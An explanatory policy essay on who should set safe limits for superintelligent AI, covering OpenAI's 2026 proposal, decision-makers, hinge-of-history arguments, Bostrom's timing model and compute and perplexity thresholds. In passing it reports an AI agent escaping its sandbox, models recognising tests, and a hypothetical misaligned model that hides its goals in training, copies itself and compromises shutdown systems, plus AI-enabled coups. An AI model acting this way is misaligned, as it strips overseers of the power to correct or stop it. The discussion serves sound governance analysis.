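# Who should decide the safe limits of superintelligent AI

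## What a safe limit is and which decisions it contains

A safe limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that AI may not pass a stated point unless stated conditions hold. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, asked its rivals to agree on such limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, might be beyond control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

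Altman and Brockman gave no number for the first limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also named no one to check that companies obey it and no penalty for companies that don't. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society has no established procedure for deciding that.

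### Superintelligence, frontier models and limits

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, defines it more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The difference matters when a rule uses the word. Under the stricter definition, a company could argue that the rule doesn't cover its system because the system is still worse than skilled humans at one task, such as telling jokes.

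Speed causes a similar problem. Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* describes a hypothetical computer that is no more intelligent than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but a million times faster. In a week it would do a million weeks of human-level work, or a little over 19,000 years. Whether that computer is superintelligent depends on whether speed counts as ability, and anyone who drafts a limit has to decide whether it does.

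A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model leaves this category when other models overtake it, even though it is no less capable or dangerous than before. A rule for "frontier models" and a rule for "models above this level of ability" can therefore cover the same systems at first and different ones later.

A conditional limit can be effective when someone other than the company it binds judges whether the conditions have been met. Nobody may sell a new medicine, for example, until trials satisfy a regulator, and many candidate drugs never get that far. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on OpenAI's post, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point if the company that wants to pass a threshold also judges whether it has met the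 conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an unconditional limit. In early December 2026 he called on Congress to ban superintelligence outright, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### The other "Super Intelligence"

The US executive branch now uses almost the same word much more broadly, for AI in general. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. A few days before the order, Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was taking over an existing technical term.

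The order's definition refers to the US Code's definition of artificial intelligence. The Code's definition, which Giella reproduced, covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes spam filters and software that recommends what to watch next.

The change is also incomplete and uneven. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at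 or near real superintelligence. Even willing agencies mix the terms. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but that half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

Readers therefore need to know how a proposal defines superintelligence before they can judge its argument. The federal definition of "Super Intelligence" covers AI of every kind, so a federal promise to promote it is little evidence of whether officials want machines that outthink everyone. A bill to "limit Super Intelligence" could apply to spam filters if its drafters used the same definition.

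### Six decisions inside one rule

Suppose a limit bars any company from training a model that can do a month of an AI research team's work without human help, until the company shows that people can still follow what the model is doing. This limit contains at least six decisions, and whoever adopts it either makes each one or leaves it to someone else.

1. What to measure. The invented limit uses a month of research work. It could have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, or perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure of how badly a model predicts text. The choice determines which models the rule catches.

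2. How much risk to accept. No test can make it certain that people will be able to follow a model, so someone has to say what chance of error is tolerable. Small chances also mount up over a series of thresholds. If each of ten steps carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. At 0.1 percent a step it is about 1 percent.

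3. Who must prove safety. The burden of proof is the rule that settles whether developers must show safety or others must show danger. It matters most when the evidence is thin, which for a new kind of system it usually will be. With the burden on the company, thin evidence means that the company waits. With the burden on a regulator, the company goes ahead.

4. Who checks. The company's own staff, a hired auditor and a government laboratory could all run the same test on the same model. They would have different access to it, and different reasons to hope for a pass.

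5. Who can stop the work. This comes apart from checking more easily than one might expect. An evaluator can find that a model fails the test, publish the finding, and then watch the training continue.

6. Who may loosen the rule. Altman and Brockman want limits that evolve, and they expect them to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under a rule of that sort, the power to revise could end up mattering more than the power to write the first version. OpenAI already expects to revise its own operating principles, and in OpenAI's *Our principles* the company promises to be transparent about when, how and why it does so. That gives outsiders notice of a change. It gives them no vote on it.

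Different bodies can make different decisions about a limit, as they do with drink-driving. In most US states the legislature has set the limit at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent. A federal agency tests breathalysers and publishes a list of the models that work well enough. A police officer takes the reading and can stop the driver from continuing. Prosecutors must prove the offence in court. Only the legislature may change the limit, as Utah's did when it lowered it to 0.05 percent.

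OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* includes the principle that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society", and splitting the decisions in this way is one answer to that concern. But splitting them can also cause delays. Drink-driving law works with so many groups involved because the legal limit rarely changes and a breath test takes minutes. With AI, people disagree about what to measure and the systems change from month to month, so a checker could easily spend half a year testing for the wrong thing while the body with the power to stop the work waits for the result.

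### Five tests for a decision-maker

Companies, governments, international bodies and the public all have some claim to these decisions. Five tests help compare them: competence, independence from those who profit, accountability to those affected, speed, and power to enforce. Each test has a history in everyday technologies.

Competence means being able to understand the evidence. In 1960 a company applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the European market. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the Food and Drug Administration, delayed approval because she thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. A reviewer who could not understand the data would have had no grounds to do this. During the delay, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

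Kelsey was also independent, because she had nothing to gain from approving the drug. Expertise and independence are hard to find in the same people, as the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later criticised Boeing for withholding important information from the regulator, and criticised the conflicts of interest that came with letting its employees act on the regulator's behalf. The problem is more acute for AI, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

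A body is accountable when the people who bear the harm can remove it, overrule it or take it to court. People in Flint, Michigan, had no such power over the officials who made decisions about their drinking water. In 2014, while a manager appointed by the state governor ran the city, Flint began drawing its water from the local river. Officials did not require proper corrosion treatment, and lead leached from old pipes into the tap water. The elected city council voted in March 2015 to return to Detroit's water, but the vote did not bind the manager then in charge, and he refused. Superintelligence could affect nearly everyone, including people in countries that build no frontier models. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design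 a mechanism for that.

How fast a decision-maker must be depends on the decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules to cut the lead in petrol in 1973, and the final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Leaded petrol stayed the same during those 23 years, but AI will change while officials deliberate. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent got out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was training. Someone has to be able to make that kind of decision within hours. A slow assembly might still be a good place to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a candidate can be too slow for one decision and fast enough for another.

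Power to enforce is the ability to make others abide by a refusal. In 2014 researchers found that some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For more than a year the company blamed technical problems. Then federal and Californian regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars' software detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. The researchers already had the evidence, but the regulators could compel an explanation because Volkswagen needed their approval.

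### Who holds each decision in December 2026

By default, AI developers mostly set the safe limits themselves, and each chooses its own measures and acceptable level of risk. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores and suggested perplexity as a common measure, but its rivals don't have to adopt it. No general federal law in the United States requires a developer to prove safety before training a more capable model.

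Outsiders do some of the checking, on terms the companies accepted voluntarily. The White House accord of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as industry self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and police their own rules. The federal Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders Trump named in October, has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

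The power to stop work is more divided. A company can halt its own training, as OpenAI did. Governments can use general powers such as export controls, and under the European Union's AI Act the European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market, though that power covers sales more than training. A company that wrote its own limit can usually loosen it without anyone else's consent. Voters make none of the six decisions directly.

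## Judging what is at stake: could this decision shape history?

AI companies make most of these decisions, and how much that matters depends on how much harm a bad limit could do. If a weak limit let through a few years of faulty products, ordinary politics could repair the damage. But some philosophers think the arrival of superintelligence could determine whether humanity survives and how people live for as long as it does.

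Most of them use a phrase from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) notes that Parfit asserts this in his books without arguing for it. Parfit was also writing about technology in general. The narrower argument about AI owes most to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument needs four premises: that superintelligence would give decisive power, that it may arrive fast, that early choices about it may be irreversible, and that few people may make them.

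### The four premises

Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "might well get a decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to impose its goals on everyone else. If people controlled the system, those goals would be theirs. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) says such power might come from cheap machines that do almost all human work, including the research that produces better machines. The paper assumes this and doesn't try to prove it. The premise is weakest on how a superintelligence would turn thinking into action, since it would need electricity, computers, money and somebody or something to carry out its plans. Without them, its intelligence would give it little power to act. But companies and armies keep connecting AI to these things, which makes the premise easier to believe than it was in 2014.

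Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme case of how fast AI could advance. Through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human work, an AI outthinks all of humanity combined within days or weeks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) used measured trends to forecast slower progress. They estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which models use it about tenfold. Together these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research at a given level of ability grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If AI research effort ever matches the human total, they argued, the combined effort will rise sharply, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

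"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster progress would affect decisions by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. In that timeline, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The paper's forecast extrapolates a long way, and some research can't speed up this much, such as drug trials that have to wait to see whether patients recover.

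Fast change is less alarming if people can undo it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that early choices about protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, still shape the internet. Engineers could replace those protocols at great expense, but the turning-point argument requires a choice that later people can't reverse even when most of them want to. Extinction is irreversible, but it is harder to show that a political arrangement could be.

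The worry that only a few people will make the choice is older than AI. MacAskill (2019) quoted C. S. Lewis in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Lewis warned in the 1940s that mastery of nature could mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions". With superintelligence, the few might be the heads of a handful of companies and the governments able to overrule them. But policy can change how many people decide. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

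The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent. Even 6 percent is high for something that could permanently affect everyone.

### Extinction and loss of control

A limit could affect the distant future in three ways. It could prevent extinction or a loss of control to AI, prevent lock-in or help cause it, or delay the benefits of AI. A limit that helps with one of these can make another worse.

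Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this could happen. Developers currently rely on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour, then train the model to avoid it. That works less well once a model does things its evaluators can't understand. A model with goals of its own might behave well throughout training, and by the time anyone noticed the problem, it might have copied itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. Even if people survived, they could lose the power to decide anything important.

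In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. MacAskill reports that Ord attributed almost two-thirds of that risk, or roughly one chance in ten, to misaligned superintelligence. These estimates are one careful person's judgement, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk.

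Ord also thinks that the danger will pass, and the argument depends on this. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk in every century, it would have only a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries, and surviving this one would gain it a few more on average. The stakes are astronomical only if people can bring the risk down and keep it down. A limit that delayed the same danger from 2030 to 2050 would gain 20 years, which is worth having but far less valuable than securing humanity's long-term future.

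### Lock-in and seizures of power

Lock-in means that one set of values, rulers or institutions becomes very hard to change. Dictatorships have often seemed permanent and then ended. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but commandos refused to attack the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime. Francisco Franco ruled until he died in 1975, and Spain held free elections less than two years later.

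AI might close off all of these exits. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators need supporters, who can desert them. Drones and robots completely loyal to one person would not desert. A country far enough ahead economically might have no rival able to defeat it. A ruler's death might not end the regime either, because engineers can copy an AI system unchanged, and the ruler could leave behind a whole administration that held his views. AI could also bind people who acted freely. For example, two countries might have it enforce a treaty indefinitely, even after both regretted it.

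Before anyone can lock in power, they have to take it. An insider could plant hidden instructions in the AI that runs an army, or an elected leader could turn that AI on the opposition. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leading company might build an automated army from scratch, but only if factories multiplied very fast and no government interfered in the meantime. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about small groups using AI to seize power, commented that such a plot would make loss of control more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to watch it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself.

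No regime has done any of this, and "forever" is a strong claim. Machines break down, ruling groups quarrel, and an AI copied unchanged for centuries would meet situations its designers never imagined. But a tyranny that lasted 300 years because its soldiers couldn't desert would still do great harm.

Fear of catastrophe has helped people seize power. In March 1933, weeks after a fire at the German parliament, the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliamentary consent. The act was due to expire after four years, but a parliament made up of Nazis and their guests renewed it. In *Are we living at hinge of history* (2020), Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, warns that "the greater the threat the more severe the emergency powers". The article mentions researchers who have argued that preventing malevolent AI may require constant surveillance of every living person.

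Work by people who fear superintelligence has the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that it might be better if some actor gained a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if a catastrophe threatened. Such an actor could enforce a safe limit on everybody, but it would also be in the best position to lock in its own rule. Anyone who proposes a powerful enforcer therefore has to explain who could remove it.

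### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, some of the people who die during a delay in building it would otherwise have lived much longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out what timing would be best for people already alive.

He started with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

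(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Waiting can also make the launch safer, so Bostrom added a launch risk that falls as safety research advances. If that risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the delay is a little over nine years. With 10 percent it is zero, because about 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes in the first year of waiting, while the launch risk would fall by only one percentage point. In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom often finds a case for moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can test the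 system itself.

These results count only people who are alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. Including them can reverse the answer. At current rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. In a modest scenario from MacAskill, a billion people live in each century for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, or 10,000 trillion people in total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 100 trillion lives on average, more than 100,000 times the number lost to the delay. Someone who counts future people this way should accept almost any delay that makes superintelligence slightly safer, even if they might accept very little delay when counting only the living.

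Measuring life expectancy also leaves out consent. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would therefore be worthwhile if the remaining 4 percent could expect to live 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would let a company or a government make that trade on their behalf. Interests also differ among people alive today, since the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch, while waiting is less risky for the young and healthy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

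Bostrom is more convincing when he lists the ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny, and a short pause could become a permanent ban. A body that can stop AI development therefore needs a way to let it resume.

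### Is this really the most influential time?

People in many periods have thought their own time was decisive. In the third century BC the minister Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill uses this to show how easily people overrate the events around them. But the example is awkward for him, because Qin did unify China, and the ideal of a single Chinese state has lasted for more than two thousand years.

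MacAskill begins by defining how influential a time is by how much good, in expectation, someone living then can do by spending an extra unit of resources directly. He chose this definition to help donors who care about the distant future decide whether to give now or invest. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

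His main argument concerns the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence. If civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this century is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the evidence, such as rapid progress in AI, is 1,000 times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it is not. The odds then rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, a probability of about 9 percent.

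A factor of 1,000 is generous. MacAskill estimates that a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and he considers a factor of 100 decisive. In his 2019 post, he put the evidence for a hinge at 100 or less. He reasoned that at least one of the past hundred centuries would have looked like a hinge to the people living in it, with candidates including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars.

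Ord replied in the comments that the result came mostly from the uniform prior, which he thought was the wrong one. An early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one, so earlier centuries should get more weight. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n periods a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which makes the chance for this century roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so on that basis the chance is about 1 in 20. A variant of the rule that he likes better halves both chances.

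The same evidence leads to very different conclusions from these starting points:

| Prior | Evidence 3 times likelier if true | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, 2019) | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (example above) | 0.03% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, by centuries) | 0.15% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, by lives) | 14% | 84% | 98% |

The rows cover slightly different claims. As MacAskill pointed out, Ord was estimating the chance that a one-off event such as lock-in happens this century, while MacAskill was asking whether this is the most influential time. A lock-in that nobody could influence would count only toward Ord's estimate. MacAskill also objected that Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first cities or the first computers. Ord replied that MacAskill's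 method leads to an implausible conclusion, because it would leave almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century even after people had taken the evidence into account.

Ord's question is more useful for judging a safe limit. Donors can invest their money and leave the choice to a later century, but legislators can't wait that long to set rules for AI that companies are building now. If legislators do nothing, the companies' own limits apply. A decision also doesn't have to be the most important in a million years to deserve great care. MacAskill rejects that argument for donors, since an enormous opportunity today may still be worse than one they could save for. But he also wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1 percent chance of living at the hinge of history could justify significant spending on preparing for it.

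His other argument, which doesn't depend on the prior, is more useful to anyone designing a limit. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, thought slavery natural and had never heard of most of the dangers that now worry philosophers. If that person had wanted to help the distant future, they would have done best to leave their money to someone better informed. People in 2200 will probably see us in much the same way. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) criticises both this argument and the one from priors, and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. Still, if later generations are likely to know better, that is a reason to leave them as many choices as possible, and lock-in would take those choices away.

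### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this discussion starts from the wrong picture of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without becoming a separate species. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

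Their prediction rests on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and adapt to them. Diffusion can be slow, as it was with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. If AI spreads this slowly, institutions will have time to notice and correct mistakes, and the premises about speed and irreversibility look much weaker.

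Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that society can control AI with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restrictions on what a system may access. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they want policy to favour resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They think keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure and concentrate power. That is a serious objection to any safe limit that depends on one authority, even if superintelligence is possible.

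Rapid progress in 2026 makes part of their view harder to hold. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some people who found it disappointing became more open to the idea of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By that standard, no single impressive model refutes them either. But the gains of 2026 came from many models and several companies, and they are strong evidence against any expectation that AI's abilities would soon level off. They are weaker evidence against the claim about diffusion, because better performance at mathematics doesn't by itself change how a hospital is organised. In May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) still said the fundamental question was whether AI is normal.

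Slow diffusion offers the least protection where nobody outside an AI company has to adopt the technology. A company can use its newest model for AI research on the day it finishes training, so recursive self-improvement could run well ahead of the wider economy. The OpenAI agent that got out of its sandbox in September did so without depending on adoption by customers. Gradual adoption can also end badly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresaw chief executives being able to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. If they did so over 20 years, each step might look like an ordinary business decision, but few people might be left who could run the company without the AI.

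### Quick to stop, slow to commit

People can't correct an irreversible mistake after seeing its effects, so their only protection is to have a say beforehand. For this reason, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants humanity as a whole to decide deliberately whether to build AI that is more than a tool, rather than leave the choice by default to a race between companies and nations. But wide consent takes time, and AI might advance too fast to allow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a compressed Cuban missile crisis in which President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

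MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. While nobody knows who will lead, every company and country has a reason to insure itself against losing, but the eventual winner will have much less reason to do so. They also want data centres and chipmaking spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to frontier AI. This would make it harder to seize power, but any safe limit would have to bind more parties.

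For the emergencies that remain, stopping and going ahead can have different rules. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a fault can pull a cord to stop the line without asking a manager. A safe limit could let a few people halt a training run at once, but require much wider agreement before anyone takes a step that can't be undone. Since halts have downsides too, each one could lapse unless a broader body renewed it. An expiry date isn't enough by itself, since the Enabling Act had one too. The people holding the emergency power must also be unable to fill the renewing body with their own supporters.

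## Choosing what the limit measures

A person with the power to halt a training run needs to know when to use it. The people who draft a safe limit can set that point based on the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, what it can do in tests, or how well people can monitor and restrain it. The choice also affects who holds power, because outsiders can measure some of these things themselves but must rely on the company's reports for others.

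| Measure | What someone counts | Who can count it | When the warning comes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) | The company or its cloud provider; others roughly, from its chips | Before training | Better methods get more ability from the same compute |
| Prediction quality | Average loss on a chosen text | Anyone with the text and the model's probabilities | During training | It leaves out later training and depends on the text |
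| Tested capabilities | Tasks the model completes | Anyone with access and skilled staff | Mostly after training | Tests differ from real work, and models can recognise them |
| State of safeguards | Share of bad behaviour that monitors catch | The company, or outsiders with deep access | Once there is a model to monitor | Testers can count only the misbehaviour they know about |

### Training compute

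Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the company achieves, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company knows these figures roughly in advance, so a regulator could refuse permission before training starts.

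Aguirre wants hard caps on the compute used for both training and operation. Companies would first have to report their compute in a standard way. The law would then set the caps, and security features in AI chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce them. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make these chips. The cap on operation is partly meant to stop AI from running too fast, and it would apply even to a system that took little compute to train.

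A fixed cap weakens as researchers learn to get more out of each operation. Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods triple the efficiency of training every year. After three years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the law passed. To keep models at the original level of ability, legislators would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keep lowering it. Each cut would restrict smaller companies, and perhaps eventually university laboratories. Legislators would also have to guess how fast methods are improving, since companies keep most of theirs secret.

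A cap might slow this erosion if it covered research as well as finished models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), observes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute, and that researchers learn what works largely by experiment. With fewer chips for experiments, they would probably find fewer improvements. Zach Stein-Perlman gave a similar reason for preferring compute caps in a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He argued that companies will keep accumulating better methods if a rule limits only the models they train.

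### How perplexity works

OpenAI's preferred measure looks at what a company gets for its compute. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. That average is the loss, in units called nats, and perplexity is its exponential:

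loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 37 percent has a loss of 1.00 and a perplexity of 2.72. This perplexity means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.72 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 0.90, perplexity falls to 2.46 and the typical probability the model gives the correct token rises to 41 percent.

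That seemingly small gain adds up over a long text, because the probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a loss that is 0.10 lower makes that product e¹⁰⁰ times larger, or more than 10⁴³ times.

### OpenAI's data and the 2026 acceleration

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He admitted that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of text. Since surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, he says, a perplexity-based measure could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence,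 and would still work when AI did much of the development itself.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

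Pachocki matched these abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do. Researchers can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but particular abilities are much harder to predict, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) examines why. A limit at 0.70 would therefore give early warning of new abilities without identifying them.

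The warning time might also be short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one, so a regulator that took six months to decide would be too late.

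But a few months of data from one company don't establish a lasting trend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep fall is partly catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph came from OpenAI's method of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

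Two indexes of tested ability don't show the same break in trend. METR researchers hypothesized in early December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, a regulator would see a sudden acceleration when looking at loss but not when looking at those indexes.

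### Who controls the test text

A loss score depends on the text as well as the model. Standard legal clauses, for example, are easier to predict than a good novelist's next sentence. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and critics pointed out that newer models have had more training on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested models with publicly downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The choice of mixture hardly changed the main result, though scores on individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely. Ivanov used only text from after the models' training data ended, so that they couldn't have memorised it.

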